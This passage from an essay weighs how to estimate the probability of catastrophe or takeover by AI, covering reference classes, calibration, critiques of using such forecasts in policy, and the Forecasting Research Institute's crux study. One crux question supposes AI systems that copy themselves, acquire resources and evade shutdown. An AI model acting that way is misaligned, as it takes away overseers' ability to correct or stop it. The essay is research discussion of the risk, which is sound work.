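If the analyst had instead recorded both optimistic outcomes as "no catastrophe", the experts would have agreed, and the rule would have given a belief of about 0.01%. Dividing up the ways of surviving more finely therefore changes the answer from 0.01% to 100%. With the finer division, Yager's rule avoids this false certainty by giving catastrophe a belief of 0.01% and a plausibility of 100%, but that range is so wide that it is almost useless to a policymaker. Lohn acknowledges that the combination rules can produce paradoxes and that none is right for every case, and recommends the two extra numbers mainly to get experts to say how much they do not know.

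## Reference classes and track records for an unprecedented event

Asking experts how much they don't know gives them no new evidence. No AI has ever caused a catastrophe of the kind Carlsmith describes, so a forecaster who wants a frequency has to count something else, such as how often comparable events ended badly or how often the people making forecasts about AI have been right about other things.

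### Events that resemble the arrival of superhuman AI

Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected classes of events to which the arrival of superhuman AI might belong. He used them to estimate the probability of human extinction and the share of the resources now available to humans that AI would control. The share is not a probability of disaster, and a large one could even be good for people. The table gives the range he found in each class for the first fifty years.

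| Class | What he counted | Extinction | Resources controlled, or society transformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusually capable species | Extinctions and land use after humans, apes or invasive mammals appeared | 0 to 67% | almost 0 to 50% |
| Earlier inventions | Threatening ones that caused extinction, major ones that transformed society | 0.6% to 6.3% | 1.3% to 17.8% |
| Alleged extinction threats | Asteroids, supernovas, biological weapons | 0 to 0.06% | – |
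| AI systems so far | Serious incidents, work that AI could automate | 0 to 0.1% | 34% to 69% |
| Governments and companies | Their share of spending, assets and jobs | – | 4.7% to 50% |
| Consumer products | Recalls and other serious defects, as a stand-in for extinction | almost 0 to 58.5% | – |

Freitas-Groff then averaged the classes, giving the most weight to capable species and the next most to known extinction threats. Depending on how he interpreted and combined them, the probability of extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, and AI's share of resources from 5% to 60%. He thought the risk of existential catastrophe, which includes permanent disempowerment, should lie between the extinction probability and AI's share of resources.

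The method of averaging matters here as much as it did in Bates's survey. The arithmetic mean gives a probability of extinction of nearly 4%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives about 0.03%. Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough, and some of the averages must be wrong. For example, his average for AI's share of the economy is 30.5%, lower than the smallest figure in that class.

The choice of reference class matters even more. About half of megafauna (very large animal) species died out after humans arrived. Freitas-Groff thought AI might be less exceptional than humans, so he also divided this figure by eight, the number of great ape species, because as far as he knew the other seven had not driven anything extinct. Dividing by the 450 primate species instead gives a much lower figure still.

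| Share of species lost | Humans only | Average great ape species | Average primate species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megafauna | 50% | 6.25% | 0.11% |
| Large and medium-sized mammals | 34% | 4.3% | 0.08% |
| All mammals (projected, next 100 years) | 16% | 2.0% | 0.04% |

The highest figure is about 1,400 times the lowest, although every row describes only the effects of humans. To choose a column, a forecaster has to decide whether superhuman AI would affect us more the way humans affected mammoths or the way gorillas affect their neighbours. She can only decide that by arguing about what AI will be like, but she turned to frequencies because she did not trust such arguments.

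Earlier inventions raise the same problem. None has caused human extinction, so the estimate depends on how one counts the harmless ones and what one assumed before counting. On Freitas-Groff's starting assumption, after n harmless cases the probability that the next one causes extinction is 0.5/(n + 1). The same history would give 6.25% if counted as seven harmless categories of threatening invention, and 0.6% if counted as 80 separate inventions.

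Critics call this "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps proposing the class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that we can at least see which class a forecaster has to rely on to reach a high or low number. That is a useful check. Few of his classes support a probability of extinction above one half, so someone who is 90% sure of extinction has to explain why AI would be deadlier to humans than humans were to megafauna. The species figures describe what happens once the more capable species exists, so they bear on the later premises of Carlsmith's argument but not on whether anyone will build such an AI.

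### Counting the forecaster's own statements

A forecaster who has no suitable reference class of events can point to her own track record. She is perfectly calibrated if 80% of the statements to which she assigns a probability of 0.8 turn out to be true, and likewise for every other probability she uses. Each statement can be about a unique event, because the reference class consists of her statements.

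In 1983 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen tried to derive the rules of probability from calibration. He required only that people's credences could be calibrated, since whether they are depends partly on how the world turns out. Suppose the resident looks at many similar levees and is 0.9 sure of each that it is weak and 0.2 sure that it is sound. If 90% of them are weak, then 10% are sound, so her two credences cannot both match the frequencies. Frequencies obey the probability axioms, so credences that break the axioms cannot match any possible set of frequencies. This reaches the same conclusion as the Dutch book argument without relying on bets.

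The argument needs an assumption about which statements to count together. If the resident pools all the statements to which she assigns a credence of 0.2, too many true statements about football could offset too few about levees, and her inconsistent credences would look perfectly calibrated. Van Fraassen therefore has to compare similar cases, which brings back the problem of choosing a reference class.

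Calibration is also different from accuracy. Suppose it rains on one of two days. A forecaster who gives rain a 0.5 chance on both days is perfectly calibrated. Another gives it 0.9 on the wet day and 0.1 on the dry one. She is not perfectly calibrated, because the frequency of rain was 1 where she forecast 0.9 and 0 where she forecast 0.1. But she is more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.01 compared with 0.25 for the first forecaster (lower is better).

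For someone combining premises, the main limitation is that calibration on single premises is little guide to conjunctions. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster considers 100 arguments with two premises each and gives every premise 80%. Of the 200 premises, 160 are true and 40 are false. If each false premise is in a different argument, both premises are true in 60 arguments. If the false premises always occur in pairs, both premises are true in 80. Multiplying gives 64. Her record on single premises is the same in all these cases, and 60 and 80 are the limits that the matchbox gives for two credences of 0.8. With six premises at 80% each, all six could be true in anywhere from 0 to 80 of the 100 arguments, while multiplying gives 26.

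She can avoid this by forecasting the second premise on the supposition that the first is true, and scoring herself only on the arguments where it was. If she is calibrated on those too, both premises are true in 0.8 × 80 = 64 arguments. But she has fewer arguments to score with each further premise. If there were 1,000 arguments like Carlsmith's and his credences were calibrated, only 135 would be left to test the fifth premise, and 54 to test the sixth.

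### The case against using the numbers in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base decisions on estimates of the probability that AI will wipe out humanity. They accept that unique events can have probabilities, and they don't mind if companies use such forecasts. But they say a government owes people a justification when it restricts their freedom, for example by stopping developers from releasing their models openly. They think a forecaster could justify a probability to a skeptic by induction, deduction or personal judgment, but that all three fail for AI.

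Induction requires a reference class. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the class, which is accurate enough to sell insurance. Narayanan and Kapoor dismiss the classes people have proposed for AI, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, because none of them shows how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or to lose control of it. Freitas-Groff's table supports them on how much estimates vary with the choice of class, but the species class provides some weak evidence about what might follow a loss of control.

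Deducing a probability requires a reliable model. Sherlock Holmes once put the probability of catching a suspect at two-thirds because he knew the man was searching for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon. Among real threats to humanity, asteroids come closest to this. Astronomers can estimate how often large impacts should occur from the thousands of small ones they have recorded, and data from nuclear tests help to show how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and government. Some researchers estimate how much computation a human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but that does not show whether people would stay in control of it.

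For an unprecedented event, forecasters are left to rely on judgment. The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity from June to October 2022. Hadshar reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. The AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found ordinary speculation, with no special evidence or models behind it.

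### Whether a record could test rare events

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any forecaster can have a track record relevant enough to show whether to trust them on extinction from AI. Skill at predicting elections may not carry over to AI, and extinction is too rare and too far off to score. To illustrate the problem of rarity, they imagine two forecasters, F and G. F always gives the true probability, and G does too, except that G says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the two forecast different events, it would take about a trillion forecasts for F to be reliably ahead on the Brier score, and about a hundred million on the logarithmic score, a common alternative. They conclude that nobody could detect a habit of overestimating rare events.

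This exaggerates the difficulty, because a total score mixes G's few bad forecasts with a huge number of good ones. We can check the 1% forecasts separately. Only about 0.5% of them come true, and about 3,000 would usually be enough to detect this. Larger errors take fewer forecasts to detect. If someone gives 1% to 300 events whose real chance is one in a million each, probably none will happen. A calibrated forecaster who made 300 forecasts of 1% would have only a 5% chance of seeing none come true. The greater difficulty is finding 300 past events that resemble humanity losing control of AI.

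Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates are too high. People who worry about AI are more likely to become AI safety researchers or to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score infinitely penalizes a forecaster who calls an event impossible if it then happens, so they think an unsure forecaster should report the high end of her range. However, they note that she expects the best score if she reports the mean of the range. For a single event, the mean is the right credence anyway, as the house and the two-headed coin showed, so this incentive does not inflate the estimates.

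### Replies

A reader of the essay objected that uncertainty is also a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's own policy advice. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, but if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they know this. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and the reader wanted policies that would also help if it were high.

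Another reader asked what assumptions about human action the probability rests on. The chance that an asteroid kills everyone might be close to zero because we would deflect it, but that would be a terrible reason not to prepare. Analysts can leave human action out when they assess asteroids, but not when they assess AI, because AI exists only if people build it and its developers work on control partly to make a better product. A policymaker therefore needs at least two conditional probabilities, one with the policy and one without it, and most estimates of P(doom) provide neither.

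A staff member at Metaculus, a forecasting website, defended the numbers as a clearer way to say what people already say in words. Readers interpret "very unlikely" very differently, and calling a risk "negligible" is also a forecast. In the staff member's example, one person puts the risk from AI at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. Both then consider an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. The first person gives the attack a 1% chance and would raise their estimate of the risk to one in a thousand if it happened. The second gives it an 80% chance and would raise their estimate only to 10.2%.

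The first person's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of the attack, multiplied by a 1 in 1,000 risk after it, already comes to 1 in 100,000, ten times the stated total. This error supports the case for stating numbers, because nobody could have found it if the person had only said "very unlikely".

The same reply used the war in Ukraine as an example. Metaculus forecasters gave a Russian invasion a 34% chance in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while newspapers contradicted one another. Russia invaded on 24 February. This shows that forecasters can usefully combine scattered evidence about an event without a clear reference class, but in this case they had plenty of evidence and learned the outcome within weeks.

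Other defenders of the numbers compare them with share prices. A particular company doesn't go bankrupt often enough to establish a frequency, yet investors include the risk in the price they will pay, and people take that price seriously. This is a good answer to anyone who rejects all subjective probabilities. But traders lose money when they misjudge a bankruptcy, and enough companies fail each year to drive the worst judges out of the market. Forecasts of human extinction lack this check because nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out.

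### Looking for questions that would change minds

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute studied why forecasters disagree so much. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. At the start, the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 25% and the skeptics' was 0.1%, the figures that Lohn reinterpreted. After eight weeks of reading, written debate and video calls, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of their disagreement.

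The definition of catastrophe was narrower than Carlsmith's, covering only extinction or at least a million years with either fewer than a million people or a tiny world economy. With a broader list of bad outcomes and a thousand years in which they could happen, the medians were much closer, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics. Much of the disagreement was about speed. The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the skeptics expected this by 2450.

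The two groups also started from different reference classes. The concerned group thought of the species that died out when humans arrived. The skeptics thought of how slowly the world usually changes, and some of them also placed the argument itself in a reference class, that of long theoretical arguments. One concerned participant summarized the skeptics' view: "As a reference class, these types of arguments are often wrong." That may be true, but nobody in the study had counted how often they are wrong. The concerned group could also make the same objection to the skeptics, since the case for survival seemed to them to require many steps as well.

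Participants then looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their credence in catastrophe. They estimated how likely the event in each question was and how high the risk would be if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the risk if it did not happen. The table shows the medians for five of the questions.

| Event by 2030 | Probability: concerned | Probability: skeptics | Risk if yes / no: concerned | Risk if yes / no: skeptics |
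|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
| The computation needed for a leading result falls a hundredfold in a month | 15% | 2% | 32% / 23.1% | 0.3% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Superforecasters' median risk of extinction reaches 5% | 30% | 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
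| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.1% |

The first two questions did the most to reduce disagreement between the groups. Nearly everyone agreed that either event would be a bad sign, though a few concerned participants would have been reassured to see evaluators catch dangerous abilities so early. The third question would increase the disagreement, because the skeptics would ignore the alignment researchers' change of mind.

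Even the best crux would not bring the groups much closer. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a skeptic, "Blake", at 0.2% and a concerned participant, "Yael", at 22.9%. Yael would rise to 30.5% if evaluators found the dangerous abilities and fall to 19.4% if they did not, while Blake would hardly move either way. Yael gives the finding a 31.5% chance and Blake gives it 15%. At a compromise probability of 22%, their expected gap shrinks from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.7. But at Yael's own probability, her average credence after the evaluation is still 22.9% (0.315 × 30.5 + 0.685 × 19.4), so the expected gap shrinks only if the finding is less probable than she thinks.

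The study is also a reason to be careful with the conditional credences in a chain of premises. Participants answered the same question twice, about two AI-caused disasters, the second larger than the first. After about ten minutes' thought, the concerned group's median estimate of the risk was 37% if the disasters happened, higher than if they did not. After about an hour's thought, it was 17%, lower than if they did not. Rosenberg and colleagues knew of little evidence that anyone is calibrated on questions like these.

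### What has happened since

Most of the questions will stay open until 2030, but the one about mathematics has effectively been answered. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed, is one of the problems that count. Romero (2026) reported in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic published a proof on 20 November 2026, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of code that a computer can check. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The question requires an expert panel to judge that an AI supplied key pieces of a solution, and a panel would very likely do so.

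Both groups had thought this unlikely, but the skeptics came closer, giving it a 20% chance while the concerned group gave it 10%. Neither group expected such an event to matter much for the risk. But their forecasts were for 2030, and a proof four years before that deadline is stronger evidence of rapid progress than one in 2029 would have been.

In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, both groups expected slower AI progress than occurred. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to an AI reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025.

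We can score a forecasting record only if we know what each number is a forecast of. The institute's later survey of experts, *Introducing LEAP*, reported a figure of 23% for "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The experts had predicted what share of their own panel would say in 2030 that progress had been closest to the rapid scenario. Readers took the figure to be the probability of rapid progress, and the institute corrected the wording after criticism. The figure is a credence about a frequency, so it can't be read as a credence in rapid progress itself. For example, an expert who is sure that exactly 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario gives almost no chance to a majority choosing it.

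### How far a record reaches

Suppose someone trusted the skeptics and the concerned group equally before November 2026. If she averaged their medians, her credence in catastrophe would have been about 10%. Suppose she then assumed that one group was right about everything. The proof would double the skeptics' weight relative to the concerned group's, because the skeptics had given it twice the probability, and her credence would fall to 6.7%. A similar calculation for the Olympiad result would shift weight the other way, towards the experts. Neither shift means much unless people who are good at predicting mathematical results are also good at predicting whether humanity will keep control of AI.

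The Forecasting Research Institute left open how far accuracy up to 2030 should count towards forecasts for 2100. How much it should count depends on the premise. A record of predicting AI progress is directly relevant to Carlsmith's first premise, that people will be able to build APS systems, but the forecasters hardly disagree about that. If the superforecasters who gave credences for his premises were certain of the first two, the product of their medians would rise only from 0.2% to 0.3%. Faster progress might also change their credences in the later premises, since it leaves less time for safety work, but we cannot tell by how much from accurate predictions of test scores.

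Forecasts about how AI systems behave in safety tests, and about how companies respond when something goes wrong, would be more relevant to the third and fourth premises. Such questions can be resolved within a year or two, and there could be enough of them to show which forecasters are calibrated. This method can't be used for the fifth premise, because a forecast of whether humanity would recover from a trillion-dollar disaster caused by power-seeking AI could be scored only after such a disaster had happened.
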